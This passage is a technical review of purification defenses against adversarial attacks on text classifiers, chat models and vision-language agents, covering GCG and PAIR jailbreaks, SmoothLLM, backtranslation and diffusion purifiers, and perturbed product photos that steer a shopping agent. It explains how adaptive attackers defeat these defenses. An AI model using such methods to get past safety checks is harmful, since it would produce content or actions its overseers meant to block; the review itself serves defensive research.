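Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Text Purification*, replaced BERT's blank-filling with a prompt to GPT-3.5. They ran TextFooler on the undefended classifier, then gave the altered texts to GPT-3.5, so TextFooler never attacked the purifier and classifier together. With 50 candidates per word, a BERT classifier then scored 81.3% on AG News and 73.5% on IMDB.

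The main prompt includes both the classifier's wrong label and the correct label, and instructs GPT-3.5 to write a similar sentence that the classifier will label correctly. For the example sentence, the prompt would include the correct label, "positive". A defender who could write that prompt would already have the answer and would not need a classifier.

Accuracy on AG News depended on the prompt. It was 78% without the instruction to make the text fit the correct label, and 52.7% with a plain request for a paraphrase. Moraffah and colleagues conclude from the 78% result that the method also works when the label is unknown. They also compare their 81.3% with the 34.9% of mask-and-refill, but this is unfair because mask-and-refill faced an attack on the whole pipeline. The clean accuracy they report is for the classifier alone, without rewriting.

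Rewriting can also change facts without changing the label. One news item reported that consumer prices had fallen because a sharp rise in energy costs had reversed. GPT-3.5 changed the cause to a significant increase in energy costs. The classifier correctly labeled the rewritten item as business, so the test counted the rewrite as a success.

*Large Language Model Sentinel* (Lin, Tanaka and Zhao, 2024) protects a language model that acts as the classifier. The purifier, LLAMOS, is a second language model whose prompt describes the task and warns of possible attacks. LLAMOS should change as few characters as possible, correct clear misspellings, remove redundant symbols, and leave unattacked sentences unchanged. It doesn't receive the correct label.

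PromptAttack uses a language model to alter a sentence in one of nine ways, including typos, synonyms and paraphrases. Lin and colleagues used it against the classifier alone. On SST-2, the attack cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 97.7% to 43.0%, and purification raised it back to 82.5%.

Lin and colleagues list the example sentence among LLAMOS's failures. The attacker inserted "not" and added a meaningless handle, "@fasuv3". LLAMOS removed the handle but kept the "not", and the classifier answered "negative". A person would give the same answer, so the altered sentence isn't an adversarial example under the usual definition. A purifier that deleted the "not" would change the sentence's meaning.

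The first version of LLAMOS failed to remove a sad face, ":(", added to the end of a favorable sentence. After Lin and colleagues added a warning about this kind of attack to the purifier's instructions, accuracy under such attacks rose from 89.1% to 97.7%, but a defender can write that warning only after noticing the attack.

They also let an attacking model and the purifier take turns. Accuracy was 96.1% after the first purification, 56.3% after the attacker altered the purified sentences, and 84.4% after another purification. Only the first and last figures describe the defended system, because the purifier always acts last in it. The attack wasn't adaptive, since the attacker's instructions didn't mention the purifier.

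| Purifier | Classifier | Texts and attack | Accuracy without purifier | With purifier | Target of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-and-refill | BERT | AG News, TextFooler, 50 candidates | 19.4% | 34.9% | Purifier and classifier |
| MaskPure, winning label only | BERT | AG News, TextFooler, 50 candidates | 16.5% | 84.0% | Purifier and classifier |
| DiffuseDef with FreeLB++ | BERT | AG News, TextFooler | 10.2% | 84.5% | Purifier and classifier |
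| GPT-3.5, given the correct label | BERT | AG News, TextFooler, 50 candidates | 19.4% (from the mask-and-refill paper) | 81.3% | Classifier alone |
| LLAMOS | GPT-3.5 | SST-2, PromptAttack | 43.0% | 82.5% | Classifier alone |

The limits on the attacks differ between studies, so the table doesn't rank the purifiers.

### The missing adaptive tests

Running TextFooler against the purifier and classifier together tests the defense better than attacking the classifier alone, but it doesn't make the attack adaptive. TextFooler relies on one score for each text, even when querying the same text again would return a different score.

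In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey whose search ended in May 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken DiffuseDef, MaskPure or mask-and-refill. No such attack seems to have appeared since. This would be stronger evidence of robustness if several groups had tried hard to break these defences and failed. PixelDefend also had a good record until Athalye and colleagues designed an attack for it.

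The gap is partly due to habit and software. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tested its defense with older attacks because TextAttack, the library most of these studies use, has limited support for newer ones.

Wang, Bao and colleagues made a partial attempt to attack a related defense, which rewrites texts at random, for example by swapping synonyms or translating into another language and back. A single rewrite undid more than half of the adversarial texts they tested. When they adapted EOT to text, the attack's success rate hardly rose. They attribute this partly to attackers searching through words rather than following a gradient.

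In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) defend a classifier without cleaning the text. Their defense, AdvFooler, adds a little random noise to the classifier's hidden states, and it came close to the best defenses under the usual query attacks. They prove that, for small noise, each word's measured importance equals its true importance plus a random error. An attacker can reduce that error by repeating the query and averaging the results. Averaging 100 queries makes the error ten times smaller.

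So a defense can score well on these tests without repairing anything. An attacker with a private copy of the system also has no query limit. The attacker would rank words by the hidden votes, keep replacements that work across many random maskings, and check the final text on new maskings. Repeating each step of a 350-query search 100 times would take 35,000 runs of MaskPure, or about 770,000 passes through BERT. A thorough attack on DiffPure takes 400,000 network runs for one image, which is the same order of magnitude, and BERT processes a short news item quickly.

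Text purifiers might survive this better than image purifiers did. An attacker can spread a perturbation over thousands of pixel values, whereas the example sentence has only seven words and few acceptable substitutes for each. This explanation still needs to be tested.

### Does the purifier do the classifying?

A language model that can repair a movie review can probably also tell whether it is favorable. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) notes that large language models can classify text accurately without training for the task. If the purifier can label the text more accurately than the classifier, the defender could use the purifier's label and drop the classifier.

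The main prompt of Moraffah and colleagues cannot address this doubt because it supplies the correct label. LLAMOS is instructed to modify an attacked sentence so that the classifier labels it correctly, which it can hardly do without inferring the correct label itself.

Some of its scores fit this suspicion. On MNLI-mm, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3.5 scored 66.4% on clean text. It averaged 67.4% on text that had been attacked and then purified, and scored 74.2% when the attack added stray characters at the end. A purifier that only undid attacks should not beat the clean score except by luck. The gains could be luck, because the clean scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each task was tested on only 128 examples.

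On SST-2, however, rewriting appears to help. GPT-3.5 scored 43.0% when it classified the attacked sentences directly and 82.5% when it classified purified ones. But PromptAttack built those sentences to fool direct classification, without accounting for the rewriting step. A fair comparison would attack each system separately, with the same language model and the same number of queries, and measure clean accuracy for both. Asking for the label directly would still leave the classifier open to attack, since *From Insight to Exploit* presents attacks on such classifiers.

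The doubt is much weaker for MaskPure, which uses BERT for both jobs, and for DiffuseDef, whose extra layer is trained only to predict noise. A language-model purifier also makes sense when the classifier was trained on information the language model lacks, such as a company's own categories for customer complaints.

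## 2023 to 2026: rewriting prompts before a chat model answers

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. In 2023, researchers began rewriting prompts before passing them to the chat model, hoping to remove whatever makes a jailbreak work. This stopped most attacks that depend on a string of gibberish. It was much less effective against harmful requests in fluent language, especially when the attacker could test prompts against the defended system.

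### Brittle strings

GCG, the attack that prompted this work, appeared in July 2023. It uses an automated search to choose about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to the end of a harmful request to make the model comply. The added text usually looks like nonsense to a person.

GCG takes about 256,000 queries to find one of these strings, and most nearby strings don't work. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured GCG success rates of 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open chat models. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in the added string could bring the rate below 1%.

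An attack on a chat model can be obvious, because the prompt doesn't have to look ordinary. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change. Prompts are also easier to purify than images, since the added string looks nothing like normal text.

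### Paraphrase and retokenization

Jain and colleagues modeled their paraphrase defense on MagNet and Defense-GAN. GPT-3.5 paraphrases the prompt, and the chat model answers the new version. Ideally, the paraphrase keeps the request but drops the adversarial string added to it.

| Chat model | GCG success, no defense | GCG success, paraphrased | Success of the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
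| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could do little for Alpaca, which answers most harmful requests even without an attack. Its small effect there came from GPT-3.5 sometimes refusing to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

Paraphrasing also made ordinary answers worse, lowering scores on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. Their own detector, which checks for improbable text, flagged essentially all the GCG prompts but also nearly one in ten ordinary prompts.

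Retokenization splits a prompt into different tokens without changing its text. For example, "studying" might normally be one token, and the defense splits it into "study" and "ing". Splitting tokens at random lowered GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but raised it from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and the model answered 11% of plain harmful requests, up from 6%.

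Paraphrase was clearly the better of the two. Jain and colleagues noted that simple defenses worked better for text than they had for images, perhaps because the attacks available for text were weak.

### SmoothLLM: random changes and a vote

SmoothLLM exploits the brittleness directly, using an idea from randomized smoothing:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a random share q of the characters in each.
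2. Have the chat model answer every copy.
3. Judge whether each answer complies with a harmful request, and take a majority vote.
4. Return one of the answers that agree with the vote.

This resembles DiffPure's noising step without the denoising. GCG's success rate fell below 1% on Vicuna and Llama 2 with more than six copies and randomly replaced characters. Even two copies, with q at 10%, reduced the rate on Vicuna from 98% to 13.9%.

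The chat model has to answer prompts full of typing errors, which lowers its accuracy. With q at 5% and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues also tried a version that uses the altered copies only for the vote. If the vote indicates no harm, the model answers the original prompt. This version matched the undefended model on a test of following instructions and protected about as well as the first version.

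SmoothLLM has a proven guarantee, but it holds only if the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the added string change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this is rarely true. In one of their tests on Llama 2, the attack's fitted success rate fell from about 21% with no changes to 10% with ten changed characters, and leveled off near 4%.

They therefore allow an attack to survive such changes with a small probability ε. If α is the chance that one altered copy gets a safe answer, the chance of a safe vote is

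Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

In their example, the added string makes up 100 of the prompt's 240 characters, and the defense changes 24 of the 240. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, α is at least about 0.93, so a vote of ten copies is safe more than 99.9% of the time.

That figure is too optimistic if some strings survive changes more often than others. The formula requires ε for the particular string used in the attack, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from an average over many strings. An average of 5% could mean that one string in twenty survives nearly every change, and more copies wouldn't help against that string. An attacker who knows of the defense would look for such strings, but the guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt.

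### What a paraphrase cannot remove

Paraphrasing a harmful request preserves its meaning, so the request stays harmful. A good paraphraser can remove gibberish that an attacker has added, but there may be nothing to remove if the attacker has put the request in fluent, persuasive language. Even if a paraphraser reduced every prompt to a plain request, the chat model would still have to refuse the harmful ones, as the Alpaca result shows.

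Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, replaced SmoothLLM's typing errors with seven kinds of rewriting. The chat model corrects the spelling, changes the tense, substitutes synonyms, translates, summarizes, paraphrases or reformats the prompt. A small trained network chooses the rewrites for each prompt, and a vote over the answers decides whether to refuse. They report that this method balanced safety and answer quality better than the other defenses they tested on three chat models.

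In some of their examples, the rewritten prompt still contained the harmful request. Spelling correction turned the gibberish at the end of one prompt into ordinary sentences but kept the request for a password-cracking program. A summary of a fluent attack kept the harmful request and the fictional story around it. Rewriting can also damage harmless prompts. Changing the tense turned an instruction to write a film review into "Wrote a detailed review".

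A vote can still help in such cases, because the chat model may refuse some versions of a request and answer others. But the refusals come from the chat model's own training, and the rewriting only gives it several chances to recognize the request.

### Backtranslation: working from the answer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, tried to get around this limit by starting from the chat model's answer:

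1. The chat model drafts an answer to the original prompt. If it refuses, the process ends there.
2. A second language model reads only the draft and guesses what request would have produced it.
3. The chat model responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too.
4. Otherwise, the user gets the draft unchanged.

If the draft contains a plan for a theft, the request guessed from it will probably ask for one directly, without the attacker's persuasive wording. In one of the paper's examples, the chat model answered both the SmoothLLM version and the paraphrase of such a prompt, but refused the direct request that backtranslation produced.

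Wang and colleagues compared the defenses on 50 harmful requests. They used PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes fluent prompts and revises them after seeing the replies. They ran it once against the chat model alone and once against each complete defense.

| Attack success rate | No defense | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 92% | 8% | 16% | 2% |
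| PAIR unaware of the defense, Vicuna | 92% | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| PAIR aware of the defense, Vicuna | 92% | 98% | 96% | 44% |
| PAIR unaware of the defense, GPT-3.5 | 64% | 30% | 22% | 12% |
| PAIR aware of the defense, GPT-3.5 | 64% | 72% | 36% | 24% |

On Vicuna, SmoothLLM and paraphrase gave no protection against PAIR once it had access to the defended system's replies. Robey and colleagues had based their claim that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks on a version of GCG, which searches for brittle strings. Random changes disrupt that kind of attack best, but a fluent prompt like PAIR's stays readable with a few wrong letters in it.

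Backtranslation did best in every row, though 44% is still a high failure rate. The true failure rates may all be higher, because a GPT-4 judge rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10 and anything below a 10, including a partly harmful answer, counted as a failed attack. Wang and colleagues did not test backtranslation against an attacker with access to the weights of both models.

Backtranslation returns the original draft unless it refuses, so it affects ordinary answers only when it refuses by mistake. These mistakes happened most often when the guessed request didn't fit the draft, so the system ignores guesses that make the draft improbable. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 ordinary prompts graded out of 10, GPT-3.5 scored 8.71 alone, 8.60 with backtranslation, 8.43 with paraphrase and 7.35 with SmoothLLM. On Vicuna, which scored 6.80 alone, backtranslation lowered the score more (to 6.34)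 than paraphrase did (to 6.69).

Backtranslation raised Vicuna's average time per ordinary prompt from 42 to 87 seconds, compared with 128 seconds for SmoothLLM. Stopping the second response after 20 tokens, enough to recognize a refusal, cut backtranslation's average to 50 seconds.

### Text diffusion and its certificates

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffTextPure, the closest equivalent of DiffPure for prompts. It corrupts each token with probability β, either masking it or replacing it with a random one. A text diffusion model then restores the prompt, much as BERT does in mask-and-refill.

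With β at 25%, attacks built on the undefended Vicuna mostly failed. GCG's success rate fell from 100% to 2%, and a stronger version's fell from 100% to about 10%. But the success rate of ICA, which uses a long, natural-looking prompt, rose from 34% to 70% with masking and to 84% with random replacement.

Some of that rise may come from the scoring, which counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. In one of the paper's examples, DiffTextPure changed "hack into" to "log into", and the chat model gave a harmless answer that this scoring would count against the defense. A purifier that replaces unusual words can also change a legitimate question, but the published tests measure refusals, not the quality of ordinary answers.

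Chen and colleagues also tested attackers with full knowledge of the system. Under these attacks, refusal rates were 0% to 2% for four defenses that use no randomness and don't rewrite the prompt, 62% to 68% for SmoothLLM, and 80% to 88% for DiffTextPure. Chen and colleagues consider the last two results overestimates because randomness hinders the search for an attack, and they caution against concluding that DiffTextPure is the safer of the two.

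They therefore calculated certificates as well. These apply to a detector, a language model that labels prompts safe or unsafe, and not to the chat model's answers. Let p be the share of corrupted and restored copies of a harmful request that the detector flags, and suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, masking hides all of them, and the copy is then indistinguishable from a copy of the original. In the worst case the detector misses every other copy, so the share it flags is still at least

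p − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.1 and d = 2, this is above zero only if p exceeds 99%. The certificate is useful only because the system classifies a prompt as harmful if as few as one in about 22,000 copies is flagged. With a threshold of one in ten, the certified number of tokens fell to zero.

The GPT-4o detector was certified against an average of about two replaced tokens, far fewer than the 20 that GCG adds. In a separate test with padding after the prompt, a Llama 3 detector was certified against between six and seven replaced tokens. Neither certificate covers inserted or deleted tokens. Each certificate used a million copies of the prompt, and the experiments took about two weeks in total on eight H800 graphics cards.

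A much larger certificate wouldn't make sense for such short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated that changing about three tokens is usually enough to make a request harmless, and a detector shouldn't flag it after that. With GPT-4o as the purifier, the certified average rose to 2.76 tokens, above the 2.12 they estimated as the most that can change before a request stops being harmful. GPT-4o could apparently restore a harmful request from context after the words that made it harmful were gone.

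### The rewriter reads the attack too

An attacker's text can influence the language model that rewrites it. In tests by Jain and colleagues, GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an ordinary prompt instead of paraphrasing it, and the chat model then replied to that answer. They also showed, in a single demonstration, that an attacker with access to the paraphraser's weights can control its output. A specially built input made Llama 2, used as the paraphraser, return a ten-token attack string intact. An attacker without that access would find this harder.

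APE-GAN had the same weakness, but a language model adds another risk because it may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to rewrite. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises this concern about defenses that use a second model to paraphrase or judge, and notes that the second model also adds a lot of computation. Backtranslation is less exposed because its second model never sees the prompt, but the attacker still influences the draft that model reads.

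Choosing a less capable rewriter doesn't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues asked Vicuna and Llama 3 to restore corrupted prompts, the models often repeated their instructions or returned nothing useful, and the certified number of tokens was zero. GPT-4o could restore the prompts when masks marked the missing words, but when random words had replaced them, it changed too much and often turned harmful words into harmless ones, so the detector missed the harmful request.

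## 2024 to 2026: purifying images for vision-language models and agents

Many vision-language models accept both images and text, so attackers can target them through either. A slightly altered photograph can make a model describe something that isn't there, write abusive text or, when acting as an agent, choose the wrong item on a web page. In 2025, researchers adapted diffusion purifiers to protect these models, but tested them mostly against attacks that didn't account for the purifier. In November 2026, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* reported that shrinking an image to fit the diffusion model destroys the small text an agent needs to read. At full resolution, the best purifiers protected an agent far better than JPEG compression did, although an attacker who knew the defense could still defeat them on some pages.

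### How a perturbed image misleads the model

A vision encoder, often the one from CLIP, turns the image into a list of vectors. The language model reads these vectors together with the question and writes an answer. The attacker can follow gradients from the answer back to the pixels, so PGD works much as it does on a classifier. To plant a particular answer, the attacker looks for a perturbation d within the budget that will

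minimize −log P(target text | g(x + d), question)

An attacker who doesn't know about the purifier g computes the attack without it. To spoil an answer, the attacker makes the correct text less probable.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* that an attack with a perturbation budget of only 2/255 cut the accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, from 74.5% to 2.9% on questions about everyday photographs. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to zero.

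An attacker doesn't always need access to the target model. In another test, the attacker used only public CLIP encoders to make images intended to lead MiniGPT-4 to describe something other than what they showed. The similarity score between its answers and the attacker's chosen text rose from 0.42 to 0.73.

When the model is an agent, its output is an action. Suppose an agent has to buy a kettle from a page showing five products, and the seller of one of them, a lamp, wants the agent to buy that instead. The seller controls only the lamp's photograph, but can perturb it so that the agent chooses the lamp.

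### DiffPure-VLM: a model that tolerates leftover noise

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) studied images that make a model produce toxic text. They paired each image with 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out such text and counted the answers that an automatic classifier rated toxic.

Random noise alone, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, raised MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic answers from 34.8% to 44.1% when added to a clean image. An attack at 64/255 raised the rate to 67.2%, and DiffPure with 50 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps lowered it to 44.5%, about the same as with random noise.

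Wang and colleagues concluded that light purification turns an adversarial perturbation into something like Gaussian noise, which a model can learn to tolerate. Their defense, DiffPure-VLM, has three parts:

1. Resize the image to 256 by 256 pixels, the size the diffusion model requires.
2. Purify it with a small amount of noise.
3. Pass it to a vision-language model fine-tuned on noisy images.

The fine-tuning used about 6,500 examples, including 2,000 on safety, and took about three hours on one A100 graphics card. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave toxic answers.

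| Fine-tuned model | Clean image | Attacked image, 32/255 | Attacked image, purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Purification removed nearly all of the attack's effect, but the attack was designed without accounting for the purifier. The attack also seems to have been much weaker than it could have been. On the fine-tuned InternVL2, it produced toxic answers 72.5% of the time with a perturbation budget of 16/255 but only 57.3% with 64/255, whereas a well-optimized attack would do at least as well with the larger budget.

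The evidence that the leftover perturbation is Gaussian is weak too. Wang and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the purified one and found that the differences had a roughly bell-shaped histogram. But those differences include everything the purifier changed, not just what remained of the attack. A histogram also doesn't show where each difference lies, so an adversarial pattern could produce the same shape. The similar rates of toxic answers are better evidence, but the experiment didn't include a clean image purified without added noise. Without that comparison, the purifier's own changes could explain why MiniGPT-4's rate stayed near 44%.

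Wang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks, but not with the purifier. They warned that the resizing might introduce artifacts.

### DiffCAP: noise until the embedding settles

DiffCAP, the purifier of Fu and colleagues, chooses the amount of noise for each image:

1. Add a small amount of noise.
2. Compute the image's CLIP embedding, the vector that summarizes its content, and compare it with the one from the previous step.
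3. Repeat until the cosine similarity between the two reaches 0.96.
4. Remove the noise with a diffusion model.

The idea is that an adversarial perturbation makes the embedding unstable, so the embedding should stabilize once the noise covers the perturbation. To set the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarity scores of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable.

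The table gives results for LLaVA 1.5 on clean images and on images attacked at 4/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions, and higher is better. TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs, such as signs and labels. FARE is an adversarially trained version of CLIP's encoder.

| Defense | Captions: clean / attacked | Everyday questions: clean / attacked | TextVQA: clean / attacked |
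|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5% / 0.0% | 37.1% / 0.0% |
| FARE | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3% / 30.5% | 27.6% / 10.9% |
| Trainable JPEG layer | 113.3 / 77.2 | 68.8% / 45.8% | 34.6% / 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 / 105.0 | 67.3% / 66.0% | 20.9% / 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 / 116.9 | 70.3% / 68.5% | 28.3% / 28.9% |

DiffPure hardly affected captions but cut clean accuracy on TextVQA by almost half. Answering a question about a street sign often requires fine detail that a caption can do without. DiffCAP, which usually adds less noise, lowered clean TextVQA accuracy by about nine points. It took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure.

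These attacks did not take the purifier into account. Fu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack at 8/255 on 100 images per dataset, using BPDA for 50 steps and averaging over three draws. LLaVA's accuracy on everyday questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.9%. But the attack approximated the purifier with the identity function when computing gradients, a method that had already proved weak against diffusion purifiers. The ordinary attack in this test was also weaker than the one in the table. It left the undefended model with 23.4% accuracy at 8/255, while the main experiments had reached zero at 4/255.

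Fu and colleagues also prove that an attacked image regains its original label once it contains enough noise. The proof assumes that the classifier favors the right label by a fixed margin at every noise level. No real classifier is likely to meet this condition, because at the highest noise level the image keeps less than 1% of its original contrast under full-strength noise. The theorem also concerns the most common label over many draws of noise, while DiffCAP uses only one draw.

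### CoDefend: a trained purifier and a prompt prefix

In *CoDefend*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits images according to written instructions, to remove adversarial noise when instructed. They trained it on pairs of attacked and clean images. The network receives the attacked image at every denoising step, so the attacker can influence the whole process, as with GDMP.

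CoDefend also changes the text. A fine-tuned Llama 2 writes a short prefix for the user's question, meant to help the vision-language model answer correctly. To get training examples for Llama 2, Zhu and colleagues searched for prefixes that made two open models, BLIP and BLIP-2, give the right answer about purified images.

On one set of attacked images, BLIP-2 answered 31.3% of questions correctly without a defense, 46.9% with DiffPure, 62.5% with CoDefend's purifier, and 65.6% with the purifier and prefix together. These figures are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests the test had 32 questions, so the prefix probably added just one correct answer.

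The prefix was less reliable against unfamiliar attacks. Zhu and colleagues trained CoDefend on a single attack and tested it on three others. In question answering with BLIP, the purifier alone did better than the purifier and prefix together under all three. Under one of them, accuracy was 50.4% without a defense, 58.8% with the purifier alone and 50.4% with the prefix added.

CoDefend's purifier changed clean images less than DiffPure did. The similarity score for LLaVA's captions of these images was 95.1 without a defense, 91.0 with CoDefend and 79.5 with DiffPure. Zhu and colleagues did not report clean-image results for question answering, where loss of detail matters more, and they did not test attacks designed to account for the defense.

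### What resizing does to small text

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* measures that loss on inputs like those an agent handles. In the main tests, the model to be protected was Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. In one task it answered TextVQA questions about photographs at their original resolution, and in the other it chose a requested product from five on a web-shop page of 960 by 540 pixels.

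The diffusion model accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels. Existing purifiers shrink the input to fit, so a 20-pixel-tall letter in a photograph 1,024 pixels wide ends up about 5 pixels tall. The researchers instead cut the image into overlapping 256-by-256 tiles, purified each one, and blended them back together.

They compared both approaches using Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise inside an attention mask than outside it. They cut its denoising from 200 network runs to four, which reduced the time per draw on a shop page from 46 seconds to about one second.

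| Clean accuracy lost with four-step Divide-and-Conquer | TextVQA | Shop pages |
|---|---|---|
| Image resized to 256 by 256 | 35.7 points | 16.5 points |
| Tiles at the original resolution | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

On 1,000 new TextVQA questions, the losses were 41.5 and 5.9 points. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, resizing caused a loss of 58.8 points. The problem is therefore not specific to one model or set of photographs.

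The 4.0-point loss depends on a vote over 20 draws. Individual draws from the same purifier lowered accuracy by 10.8 points on average. Voting reduces the loss because different draws damage different letters, but 20 draws take about 28 seconds per photograph when run one after another. An agent that purifies each image only once would likely lose the full 10.8 points, which is still far less than the loss from resizing.

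### Shop pages and an attacker unaware of the purifier

On the shop pages, the attacker could change only the photo of one wrong product, but could shift each pixel value by up to 64/255, enough to be visible. Two people who labeled samples of the photos recognized the products at least as accurately in the perturbed photos as in the clean ones.

Websites often shrink and compress the images that sellers upload, which can destroy a delicate perturbation. The experimenters therefore made "web-hardened" perturbations by optimizing them through random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. For each page, they used a set of eight perturbations, some web-hardened and others smooth and low-frequency, and scored each defense on the worst one. Without a defense, the attack made the agent choose the seller's product on 43 of 60 pages.

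The table compares the purifiers with simple transformations. JPEG at quality 60, 3-bit color and mild noise are the settings whose performance loss on clean images comes closest to Divide-and-Conquer's without exceeding it.

| Defense | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy, web-hardened attacks | Accuracy, worst of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Reducing color to 3 bits | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 36.7% |
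| Random noise of 8/255 | 2.5 points | 33.8% | 30.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 points | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger setting | 5.3 points | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| One fixed noise level, 0.2 | 4.0 points | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| SSNI | 2.5 points | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 point | 31.7% | 30.0% |

Divide-and-Conquer kept 85.0% accuracy against web-hardened attacks, while the best simple transformation kept 40.0%. It scored higher against all eight perturbations than against some of them, which should not happen. The difference is less than two pages and is probably due to random variation between draws.

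The result held on 273 new pages, where Divide-and-Conquer kept 83.2% and the best matched transformation kept 44.0%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their scores under web-hardened attacks were 78.3% and 28.3%, respectively.

However, this comparison favors the diffusion purifier. The attacker supposedly knows nothing about the defense, but web-hardening prepares the perturbations for JPEG and noise, two of the three simple transformations, and not for a diffusion model. Against an existing attack at 8/255 without web-hardening, JPEG and blur kept at least 95% accuracy. Diffusion's advantage therefore depends on which defenses the attacker has prepared for, and attacks aimed at each defense give a fairer comparison.

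DiffCAP scored low because it adds too little noise for perturbations this strong. The experimenters' version matched its published accuracy on two image-classification datasets, so the low score is not due to a faulty reimplementation. It also did worse than Divide-and-Conquer on TextVQA photographs attacked at 8/255, scoring 60.6% against 87.6%.

### Estimating the attack from the image

Divide-and-Conquer, SSNI and DiffCAP adjust where or how strongly they purify based on the image. On the shop pages, these adjustments gave no advantage over one fixed noise level.

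Removing Divide-and-Conquer's mask changed its accuracy against the unaware attacker from 87.5% to 84.2%, a difference within the margin of error. On the new pages, the difference was 1.6 points, with an uncertainty interval from −0.7 to 4.0. SSNI reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level chosen to reduce accuracy on clean images by the same amount as SSNI.

SSNI sets the noise level for each image according to how unusual the image looks. A smooth perturbation looks like ordinary shading, so SSNI raised the noise level for the attacked photo by only about 1%. A perturbation that blends in with natural content keeps this estimate too low even if the attacker didn't design it to.

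Purifying only unimportant parts of the page does not solve the loss of clean accuracy, because the attacker, the agent and the purifier all depend on the same few pixels. Blanking the requested product's photo reduced the agent's accuracy to 21.0%, about what random guessing would give. On TextVQA, an attack restricted to the letters succeeded on 25 of 50 images, while one restricted to an equal area elsewhere succeeded on 1 of 21. Purifying only the product photos lost about as much clean accuracy as purifying the whole page.

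### An attacker who knows the defense

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* then tested an attacker with full knowledge of the defense. The attack ran PGD for 60 steps, using exact gradients through the diffusion purifiers and BPDA for JPEG. It built one pixel-by-pixel perturbation and one smooth perturbation for each page. The score counts the worst result from these two perturbations and the earlier attack.

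| Defense, 60 shop pages | Attacker unaware of the defense | Attacker aware of the defense |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise of 16/255 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| One fixed noise level, 0.2 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger setting | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Divide-and-Conquer still beat JPEG by 49 points, so its advantage did not come only from how the first attack was built. On 20 of the pages, SSNI fell from 45.0% to 30.0% and DiffCAP from 25.0% to 10.0%. DiffCAP's good results under BPDA therefore did not hold under stronger attacks on shop pages.

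The stronger setting raises the noise outside the mask from 0.20 to 0.30, which lowered clean performance by a further 2.3 points. It made almost no difference against the unaware attacker, so a defender who tested only against this attacker would have had little reason to use it. Against the aware attacker, it improved robustness by 23 points. Lee and Kim had found the same pattern with DiffPure, where the best noise level was higher under a stronger attack.

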